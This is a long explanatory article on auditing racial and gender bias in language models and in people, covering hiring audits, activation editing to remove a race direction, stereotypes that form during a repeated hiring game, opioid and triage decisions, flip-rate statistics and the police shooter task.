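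The wording of a job ad may affect which group a model favors. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote twenty pairs of ads, with the same job title in each pair. One ad promised equal opportunity and structured evaluation, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which can be coded ways of excluding people. The models read a profile that stated the candidate's race and rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited that candidate.

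The exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-white candidates, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 (neither set of scores tends to be higher) to 1 (the two sets don't overlap). Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the opposite direction, but the two tests differ in more than the ad's wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated the candidate's race instead of using a name, tested much smaller models, and asked a different question. A model might give a low score because a company that wants everyone to fit in would be a worse place for a Black employee to work. Even if that were a sensible prediction, a job board that acted on it would recommend fewer jobs to Black candidates.

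In the same study, ads with words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores (an effect size of 0.31), and cooperative language partly reversed this. The job titles also changed in that comparison, from titles like Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator, so the figure combines the effects of wording and occupation.

### Why the written reasons looked fine

Employers may not be able to catch a biased decision by reading the model's explanation. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for mentions of race or gender, and had GPT-4o review them too. They found none, even in conditions with significant gaps.

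They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering. Under a less strict selection rule, it accepted Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender either.

In one published example, the same military technician's résumé got an interview under the name Tamika Williams and a rejection under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations included similar concerns about the résumé's format and a career spent in government. Long experience and an engineering degree outweighed those concerns for Williams but not for Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

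Similarly, the theory of aversive racism predicts that people discriminate when some other consideration can justify the decision. Most résumés have both strengths and weaknesses, so they offer a plausible reason for either answer.

Each of the 63 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Karvonen and Marks report no instability floor, so any one decision could have changed by chance, in which case there would be no bias to disclose. They also instructed the models to disregard race and gender, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning either. The explanations did clearly fail to reveal the overall gap, which is too large and one-sided to be chance. An employer would have to compare decisions across many pairs to find it.

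### Editing race and gender inside the model

Removing names doesn't necessarily prevent bias, because other details can suggest a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added one line saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Four open-weight models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points.

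The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models were reacting to race. The best evidence that they were comes from an experiment in which Karvonen and Marks edited the models directly.

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. This list is an activation, and it amounts to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, so text about Black candidates tends to lie further along a certain line than similar text about white ones. Karvonen and Marks found and neutralized the race direction in four steps:

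1. They ran Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios through the model in versions for each racial group, and averaged each group's activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that the most variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the whole list to length 1. This gave the race direction, *u*.
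3. They measured how far along *u* each group's average lay and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint along *u*, leaving its position in other directions alone.

The last step uses the formula

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*. Take an activation with only two numbers, *v* = (6, 3), and a race direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Then ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. If the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 5, the midpoint is 4, so the formula moves *v* back by two units, to (4.8, 1.4). Every other activation also ends up at 4 along this line, and the model can no longer use the line to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because simply setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

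The edit worked well on average. With Meta's description, Mistral's gap went from 11.6 points favoring Black candidates to 0.6 favoring white ones, and Gemma-3 12B's went from 10.3 to 0.2. Averaged over the four instructions, every remaining gap was below 2.5 points. Results for individual instructions were less consistent. With one, Gemma-3 12B's gap favoring women rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit.

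The edit also shrank the college gaps. Mistral's went from 7.6 points to 1.0 point the other way. Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction from unrelated scenarios that contained no alumni networks, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. It isn't conclusive, because the race direction could also reflect something correlated with race, such as social class.

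Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

A less obvious drawback is that the edit changed how many people the models accepted. Correcting bias can't be the whole explanation, although Karvonen and Marks consider it the main one. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black ones. Afterward, it accepted 67% of both. Mistral's rates fell from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both groups, so it treated them equally by rejecting more Black candidates. An employer who used this method would have to set the cutoff again.

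The method also requires access to a model's internal activations. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have this access, but an employer who rents a closed model usually doesn't. Karvonen and Marks tested the method only on the four open-weight models.

### How bias can develop during the task

In all of these tests, the model is already biased before the test begins. A decision-maker can also start with no preference between groups and acquire one from experience. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) showed this in people, using made-up groups, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*.

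The 1,310 online participants recommended people for jobs in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, they chose among four applicants for a job, one from each of four groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The twenty jobs ranged from doctor and lawyer to childcare aide and janitor. Participants learned immediately whether their choice had succeeded, and earned more money for more successes. They didn't know that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

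Participants who made their own choices tended to sort the groups into different kinds of work. They also came to see some groups as more competent or trustworthy than others. Comparison participants, who watched the mayor choose at random, saw hires spread much more evenly and reported smaller differences between the groups.

Chance can start this process because managers only see how the people they hire perform. Suppose a participant has ten medical jobs to fill and keeps choosing the same group until someone fails. The first group will get all ten jobs if its first nine hires succeed, which happens 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the participant will then never discover that the other groups were just as good. If the first doctor fails, which happens 10% of the time, that group may get no more medical jobs. People also generalize, so a group that did well as custodians may get the dishwashing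 jobs too.

This harms the groups, since each becomes confined to certain kinds of work for no reason. It doesn't hurt the participant's results, because any choice has the same chance of success.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the same game to language models. To measure the sorting, they divided the jobs into four classes and calculated the entropy of each group's hires,

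*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the group's hires that fall in class *j*. Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over many runs of the game. It is therefore 0 for perfectly even hiring and 2 for complete segregation. A group with about three-quarters of its hires in one class and the rest spread evenly would score 0.84, and one with 90% in one class would score nearly 1.4.

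| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to spread perfectly evenly. The leading models sorted the groups much more than people did on average, although Qwen's score was not clearly different from the human average. Written reasoning reduced the sorting in most models, but often not significantly.

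Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) similarly found that more advanced models showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias in simulations where models acted as people making decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models learn more readily from past outcomes, which in this game means learning from noise. Developers have replaced these models too, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

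### Why a name swap misses it

A matched pair always tests the first round, because the model receives each version in a fresh request with no earlier hires to learn from. The test therefore misses a preference that would develop by round ten. Wu and colleagues found that models with better scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark made up of separate questions, did more sorting in the hiring game.

Giving the model a history and then averaging over many runs wouldn't solve this. The Tufa might become doctors in one run and janitors in the next. Over a hundred runs, every group could get about a quarter of the medical jobs, and the average gap would be close to zero even though each run produced a segregated city. A tester has to measure the sorting within each run before averaging.

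Wu and colleagues checked that the sorting developed during the game. The groups mostly ended up in different jobs from run to run, which would be unlikely if the models associated certain names with certain work. They also asked five models for single decisions, pooled 400 of them for each model and prompt, and got scores from 0.03 to 0.23. They consider these scores well below the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for 40 decisions, and with 400, random choices would score only about 0.02. Some models therefore probably had slight biases from the start, most clearly Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. That model's assignments also varied least between runs. Its initial biases are far too weak to explain a score of 1.79 by themselves, but they may have influenced which group got its first chance at which job.

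With real groups, initial preferences matter much more. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group, such as surgeon, janitor, nanny and programmer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the groups about as strongly as before, but now in much the same way every time, which Wu and colleagues attribute to existing stereotypes. Both models had favored Black candidates when making interview decisions in Karvonen and Marks's study. A model can evidently favor a group when choosing whom to interview for one job and still assign that group to lower-status work when filling a range of jobs. The game encourages sorting by race, because race is the only information the model gets about the applicants.

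More information about the applicants reduced the sorting. In a version where the model placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by only 0.42. This is another exception to the idea that realistic details bring out more bias. It makes sense because relevant details give the model something other than ethnicity to explain why a placement failed.

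Lower success rates also made hiring more even. When only 10% of hires succeeded, frequent failures led models to keep trying other groups, and GPT-4o's direct answers spread hires about as evenly as random choice. But when Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o's own estimates of realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its score rose again to 0.82.

Asking the models to be fair had mixed results. A bonus for hiring from groups that had held fewer jobs of that type worked much better, and brought almost every model below the random baseline. The bonus changes the model's objective, so it makes hiring less successful if the groups really do differ in what they are good at. It lowered the success rate in a version where each job type had one group that suited it.

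How well these findings apply to a real hiring system depends on whether the model receives feedback on the people it chose. A program that screens each résumé in a separate request receives none. An agent that keeps notes on past hires might, but the feedback would take months to arrive, while the game provides it immediately. An employer could test such an agent by giving it the same invented hiring history twice, with the groups swapped the second time, and checking whether its next choice favors the group that happened to do well.

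## Pain treatment and emergency triage

No instrument measures pain, so a doctor deciding whether to give a strong painkiller has to judge how much the patient is suffering. According to the theory of aversive racism, people discriminate most in ambiguous decisions like this one. Language models learn much of their medical judgment from text that doctors wrote, so they might treat pain unequally too.

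### How doctors treat Black and white patients' pain

Dickason, Chauhan and colleagues (2015), in *Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief*, reviewed five years of charts from an emergency department in the American Midwest. Among patients given a painkiller for back pain, 72% of white patients but only 50% of Black patients got an opioid, a strong and potentially addictive drug such as morphine. Of the 17 doctors who had treated more than 25 such patients, 16 gave opioids more often to white patients. There was no significant gap for broken bones, which an X-ray can confirm. This fits the idea that doctors discriminate only when a diagnosis is uncertain, but there was also no significant gap for migraines, which an X-ray can't confirm.

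The size of the gap varies widely between studies. *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing* compares older patients of the same primary care physicians. These physicians prescribed opioids for new back pain to 11.5% of white patients and 9.9% of Black patients, a gap of only about 1.5 percentage points.

Patients in hospital records can differ in ways that their charts don't show, so researchers have also used invented patients. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white medical students and residents two short cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, each identified by a name and a racial label. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. Hoffman and colleagues counted a narcotic painkiller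 as the accurate choice, because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted had recommended one.

Participants then judged fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of which were false. About half of the participants rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The most common of these was that Black people have thicker skin than white people, which 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted.

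Participants who held more false beliefs than most (one standard deviation above average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were accurate 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who held fewer false beliefs than most rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their recommendations were about equally accurate for both patients. The treatment result is less certain because it narrowly misses statistical significance in some of Hoffman and colleagues' alternative analyses.

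These opposite biases in pain ratings canceled out, so there was no racial gap on average. A tester who compared only the averages would have concluded that these trainees were unbiased.

### Doctors under mental load

Researchers have also tested whether doctors are more biased when their minds are busy. In an experiment published in 2014, 98 primary care physicians in the Veterans Affairs health system read about a Black or white patient with chronic pain and decided whether to prescribe an opioid. Physicians in the high-load group did another task at the same time, under time pressure. The table shows how many would prescribe an opioid.

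| Physicians | Mental load | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Low | 30.8% | 10.5% |
| Men | High | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Women | Low | 28.6% | 21.7% |
| Women | High | 39.1% | 15.8% |

The men favored the white patient under high load, as the researchers had predicted, but favored the Black patient by a larger margin under low load. The women favored the Black patient in both conditions, and by more under high load. The reversal may be a fluke, since it is hard to see why a distracting task would push men and women in opposite directions. The design divides 98 physicians into eight groups of about twelve, so one physician's answer changes a group's rate by about eight percentage points.

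A later paper, *The impact of patient race, patient socioeconomic status, and cognitive load* (Anastas, Wu and colleagues, 2024), did not reproduce the pattern. In its experiment, 120 residents and fellows treated twelve simulated patients with back pain. For half of the physicians, a question about another patient's blood pressure medication interrupted every case. The patient's race had no significant effect with or without the interruptions, and the physician's gender made no difference. The interruptions may have been too easy, since the interrupted physicians rated their workload at 51 out of 100 and the others at 45.

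*The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions* (Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues, 2003) also found that race made no difference to physicians' treatment plans for written cases. Written cases may miss a bias that doctors show with real patients, or the treatment gaps in hospital records may partly have other causes. Either way, a language model that treats patients equally in written cases has only matched what many doctors do in the same kind of test.

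### The pain test on 17 models

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) reports two studies. In Study 1, four small open-weight models acted as emergency physicians and assessed six patients, including one with a kidney stone, one with a broken thigh bone and one with a strained back. Each model rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.

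Each case had eight versions, one each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Young and Matthews compared every other group with white men. They stated the patient's race and sex in one condition, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington, in the other.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers. There was no racial gap, but only because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves. Young and Matthews then replaced the rating with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing and grimacing.

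Using two names for each group also prevented a false alarm. Google's gemma3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of this difference came from one white man, Greg Baker, whose pain it rated lower than anyone else's. It rated the pain of the other white man, Todd Walsh, much like everyone else's. A tester who had used only Greg might have reported a bias against white men.

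Study 2 tested 17 models in 24 configurations. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning turned on or off. The models ranged from small ones that run on a hospital's own computer to Beam, a large open-weight model released in October 2026. The closed models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models from 2025, so the results don't describe the strongest models now available. Most configurations also assessed fifty cases from Q-Pain, a 2021 collection that a clinician wrote to test for bias. For each case, the model rated the pain, decided whether to offer an opioid, and chose a low or high dose.

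Study 2 produced 1,386 comparisons with white men. In 25 of them, the *p*-value was below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but none remained significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of comparisons. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/1,386. The smallest *p*-value was about 0.0007, and it would have had to be below 0.00004 to pass on its own.

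Six differences survive a less strict correction that covers only the seven comparisons within each configuration, cue type and question, and all six favor Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss 120B and Beam rated Black patients' pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than white men's. With its reasoning on, DeepSeek also offered Black patients opioids about 10 percentage points more often. Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit favored Black candidates too. Young and Matthews found no sign that the models had picked up doctors' tendency to undertreat Black patients.

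### Small differences and undetected ones

A study with only six patients will miss most differences, so a nonsignificant result from it is weak evidence of equal treatment. An equivalence test provides better evidence, because it can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. It has three steps:

1. The researcher chooses a margin *m*, below which a difference would be too small to matter.
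2. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +*m* or more, and another whether they rule out −*m* or less.
3. If the data rule out both, the researcher declares the groups equivalent within that margin.

This usually means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and two studies each find a gap of 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7 in the first study and from −14 to 18 in the second. Neither gap is significant. The first study has shown that the gap is small, but the second has not ruled out a large bias in either direction.

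Young and Matthews's main margin for pain ratings was one point, half the change that patients typically regard as important. All 574 differences in pain ratings in Study 2 were equivalent to zero within that margin. But the margin is generous, because even the half-point bias among Hoffman and colleagues' trainees could count as equivalent to zero, so Young and Matthews also reported results for tighter margins. The table shows the results for the 238 comparisons that each question produced on the Q-Pain cases.

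| Question | Tighter margin | Looser margin | Smallest margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 237 within 0.25 points | 238 within 0.5 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 170 within 5 percentage points | 229 within 10 | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose | 118 within 5 percentage points | 222 within 10 | 15.7 percentage points |

The average differences in pain ratings are small, partly because the ratings depended almost entirely on the medical case. Llama3.2, the smallest model, gave each of the six patients in Study 1 the same rating every time, whatever the patient's identity. Its lack of a gap is as uninformative as that of the Grok model in Webster's audit, which rated nearly every candidate favorably.

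The evidence on opioids is weaker. Study 1 could not rule out gaps of about 20 points, nearly as large as the one Dickason and colleagues found for back pain. Study 2 ruled out gaps of 10 points or more for most comparisons, but the gap could still be several times larger than the 1.5 points found among primary care physicians.

The Q-Pain cases also make some kinds of bias hard to detect. Nine of the 17 configurations that assessed them offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could not have offered one much more often to any other group. In all fifty cases, the clinician's own answer was a low dose. The cases therefore can't show whether a model is quicker to refuse opioids to Black patients when a refusal might be justified, although suspicion of drug misuse is one proposed cause of the racial gap in doctors' own decisions.

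### The choice of model mattered more

Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. For white men, gemma3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and llama3.2 in 93%. Results also varied between two copies of Gemma 3 12B. A compressed copy on a local computer recommended the high dose to 6% of white men, compared with 31% for a more precise copy from a commercial provider. The two copies also ran on different software, so the compression may not be the cause. A hospital would need to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

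A bias stress test also can't show which of these models recommends appropriate pain treatment. A high dose might be right for some of the patients, but llama3.2 recommended one almost every time, and the clinician never did.

### Why other medical audits found bias

Researchers other than Young and Matthews have also found little bias in pain treatment. In 2025, Cameron Young and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini forty real cases and found that race and sex did not affect pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Other medical audits did find effects. Differences in the cases, cues, models and statistics could each explain part of the disagreement.

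In 2021, Cécile Logé and colleagues introduced Q-Pain and found significant differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups defined by race and gender. Young and Matthews used the same cases five years later and found no such pattern. The most likely explanation is the difference in models, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate most of the training that teaches current models how to respond. However, Young and Matthews also changed the instructions and answer format, which may have affected the results.

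In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave Hoffman and colleagues' task to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The models answered as simulated versions of the original 222 trainees, matched on age, sex and year of training. Pain ratings did not differ by race overall, but Black patients were less likely to get a high rating when the rater held more false beliefs about race. Deb and Rodman estimated this from the humans and models together, so it is only weak evidence about the models alone.

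Newer models still show bias in some medical tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), a test of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews, who included several Qwen models in their panel, found no consistent difference between pain ratings for men and women.

The choice of cue explains much of the contrast with the best-known audit of emergency care. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental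 health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, and advanced scans more often for people with high incomes.

Young and Matthews did not test sexuality, housing or income. Recommending more urgent care is also the opposite of the undertreatment found among doctors, although an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric referral can harm a patient too.

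In a 2026 triage audit, Philip Jarrett and colleagues found that models made harmful changes to patients' priority because of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. The first three are harder to interpret than race because they may be medically relevant, as a history of substance use can be. A tester therefore has to show that the model's reaction is harmful, which Jarrett and colleagues did by comparing the models' decisions with what happened to the patients. Another audit, Lee, Shang and colleagues' *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), did find gaps in emergency triage between groups defined by both sex and race.

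Omar and colleagues also used twenty times as many cases as Q-Pain provides. If results vary about as much from case to case in both audits, their confidence intervals would be about 4.5 times narrower (the square root of twenty). They could detect a gap of two or three points that Young and Matthews would probably miss, so both audits could be right about race.

Some audits report only a flip rate. In another 2026 audit, Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender in emergency triage cases, and the decisions of five closed models changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of matched pairs. These rates may overstate gender bias, because some of the decisions might have changed even if the patient's gender had stayed the same. Vohra and Ravikiran found in an audit that included medical triage that the format of the question can also affect results.

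### How often the same patient gets a different decision

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a medical agent makes different decisions when given the identical case again. For each patient, the agent assessed the urgency, ordered tests, received the results, reconsidered, prescribed and wrote up the case. They ran sixteen invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the software they used.

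Ten runs make 45 pairs, so sixteen cases and six decisions give 4,320 pairs. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, an instability floor of 8.7%. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution about controlled substances, a category that includes opioids. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave no criteria for advising caution, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from run to run.

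In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the agent gave the same answer all ten times. The close cases that are most likely to reveal a bias also have the most random variation, which complicates testing.

An agent's floor, meaning how often its own answers disagree, can't be guessed from another model's. Floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and neither size nor maker explained the order. Setting the model to always pick the most probable word removed the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. With the same setting, a model on an outside company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. Gao and colleagues relied on this setting in their hiring audit, so some of the changed decisions they counted may have been random.

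A small pilot shows how easily this could mislead a tester. When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared two runs with an identical patient description, 5 of 24 decisions changed. When they changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 did. Without the first number, the second would have looked like evidence of bias. (They had accidentally reworded one of the prompts, which affected both counts, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

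### Why a real gap barely changes the flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that measuring bias as the flip rate minus the floor badly understates a real difference.

Suppose the model offers an opioid with probability *p* to the first version of a patient and *q* to the second. If the tester runs each version once, the decision changes when the first gets a yes and the second a no, or the other way around. The expected flip rate is therefore

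*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

If the tester runs the first version twice instead, the same reasoning gives a floor of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The floor for the second version is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two floors is

*p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². So

expected flip rate = average floor + (*p* − *q*)².

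Suppose a model offers an opioid to 50% of white patients and 60% of Black patients with the same condition. Even when race is unchanged, two runs of the same case will differ by chance 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time for white patients and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time for Black patients. The average, 49%, is the floor for the flip rate, which is how often the decision differs when only the patient's race is changed. The flip rate here is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, only one point above the floor, even though one patient in ten gets a different treatment because of race.

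The floor has to be the average of the two versions' floors. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the first version's floor is 48%, but the flip rate is only 46%. A tester who measured only that floor would see fewer changes than expected by chance, despite a real gap of ten percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Young and Matthews often gave both versions of a patient the same random seed (the number that determines a model's random word choices), which makes the two answers more alike. When race and sex were stated, gemma3's decision about strong opioids changed in 5.7% of pairs that shared a seed and 19.3% of pairs that didn't, and only the second figure is comparable with the floor of 17.9%.

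In Study 2, Young and Matthews found that when the seeds differed, the flip rate was typically only half a percentage point above the floor. By the formula, a typical shift of about seven percentage points would be enough to produce that gap, since 0.07² is about 0.005. This estimate is rough because their figure combines opioid decisions with pain ratings and their floor isn't exactly the average that the formula requires. Still, the result is compatible with a bias in individual cases that the averages would hide.

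### Testing the direction

A flip rate counts changes in both directions equally, so it can't show which group the model favors. In the example with probabilities of 50% and 60%, a tester who ran 100 matched pairs would expect 50 changed decisions. Only the Black patient would get the opioid in 30, and only the white patient in 20. McNemar's test gives (10 − 1)²/50 = 1.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance. With 400 pairs, the expected split is 120 to 80 and the statistic is 7.6, which is significant.

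The direction is also much easier to detect than the rise in the flip rate. A tester would need about 380 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point gap, but about 19,600 for the same chance of detecting the one-point rise in the flip rate, even if the floor were already known exactly.

However, a test for the overall direction of bias can miss opposite biases that cancel out, like those of the trainees in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment. To find such a pattern in a model, a tester has to run both versions of every case many times and compare the rates for each case. Bellibatlu and colleagues needed 800 requests to run sixteen cases ten times with a single version of the patient, so testing eight groups this way would take 6,400.

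## Police dispatch and the decision to shoot

A police officer who sees a man reach into his pocket may have less than a second to decide whether to shoot. The dispatcher who sent the officer had to judge the danger from a short phone call. Both have to act on very little information, and they may use race to fill in what they don't know.

In February 1999, four plainclothes officers in the Bronx fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed immigrant from West Africa, because they believed he was reaching for a gun. James, James and Vila (2016) cite an analysis of shootings by Philadelphia police in which such mistakes, like taking a phone for a gun, were more common when the unarmed person was Black.

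### The first-person shooter task

After Diallo's death, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, built a simple video game to test whether a target's race affects the decision to shoot. Each round has four steps:

1. The screen shows one to four empty scenes, such as a park or a train station, for half a second to a second each.
2. A young man, Black or white, appears in the last scene. He is holding either a gun or a harmless object (a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet).
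3. The player presses "shoot" or "don't shoot" before a deadline.
4. The player gains 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but loses 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

A player who can't tell what the man is holding loses an average of 5 points by shooting and 17.5 by not shooting. The scoring therefore encourages shooting, but equally for both races.

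Twenty men, ten Black and ten white, each posed for two pictures with a gun and two without. Because the Black and white targets are different men, the pictures aren't matched pairs, and the comparison relies on individual differences averaging out within each group of ten.

Correll and colleagues gave one group of students 850 milliseconds to respond and another group 630. Each cell below gives the figure for white targets first, then the figure for Black targets.

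| | 850 ms deadline | 630 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot an armed man | 554 → 544 ms | 449 → 451 ms |
| Time to spare an unarmed man | 623 → 634 ms | 513 → 523 ms |
| Armed men not shot | 3.5% → 2.0% | 12.3% → 7.4% |
| Unarmed men shot | 6.2% → 7.3% | 12.0% → 16.5% |

With the longer deadline, students made few mistakes, and the bias appeared mostly in their response times. They were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. With the shorter deadline, the differences in response time were no longer significant, but students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and more often failed to shoot armed white men than armed Black men.

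The result for unarmed men is less secure than it appears in the table. Correll and colleagues left out six pictures that unusually many people had misjudged, including one of an unarmed Black man whom over 90% of participants shot. With those pictures included, the racial difference in mistaken shootings was no longer significant.

Two later experiments in the same paper used the longer deadline. The bias was stronger in students who thought most white Americans see Black people as violent, but it was unrelated to the students' own prejudice. Black and white adults showed about the same amount of bias. This suggests that knowing a stereotype is enough to be influenced by it, and the same could be true of language models.

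### Why the deadline matters

Correll and colleagues analyzed the errors with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to choose one of them. If *H* is the share of armed men a player shoots and *F* the share of unarmed men, then

- sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and
- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *z*(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution falls. A negative *c* means the player leans toward shooting. With the shorter deadline, students shot 92.6% of armed Black men and 16.5% of unarmed Black men. The *z* values are 1.45 and −0.97, so *d*′ is 2.42 and *c* is −0.24.

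Correll and colleagues calculated each student's sensitivity and criterion, then averaged each measure across students. Sensitivity was almost the same for Black and white targets (2.48 and 2.47), but the criterion was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for white ones. The students identified guns about equally well whether the target was Black or white, but they needed less evidence of a gun to shoot a Black man.

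This theory doesn't include time, so it can't explain why the deadline changes the form of the bias. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) used a model in which the player gathers noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold for shooting or for holding fire. A short deadline makes people set the thresholds closer together, so they decide sooner and make more mistakes.

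Suppose a player's evidence starts halfway between two thresholds a distance *α* apart and moves toward the correct one at an average rate *δ*, with a standard amount of noise. The chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^(*αδ*)), and the average decision takes (*α*/2*δ*) tanh(*αδ*/2) seconds. In the invented example below, evidence that a man is unarmed builds up at a rate of 2.5 if he is white and 2.0 if he is Black.

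| Distance between thresholds | Unarmed men shot, white → Black | Decision time, white → Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hurried) | 7.6% → 11.9% | 170 → 190 ms |
| 2 (careful) | 0.7% → 1.8% | 395 → 482 ms |

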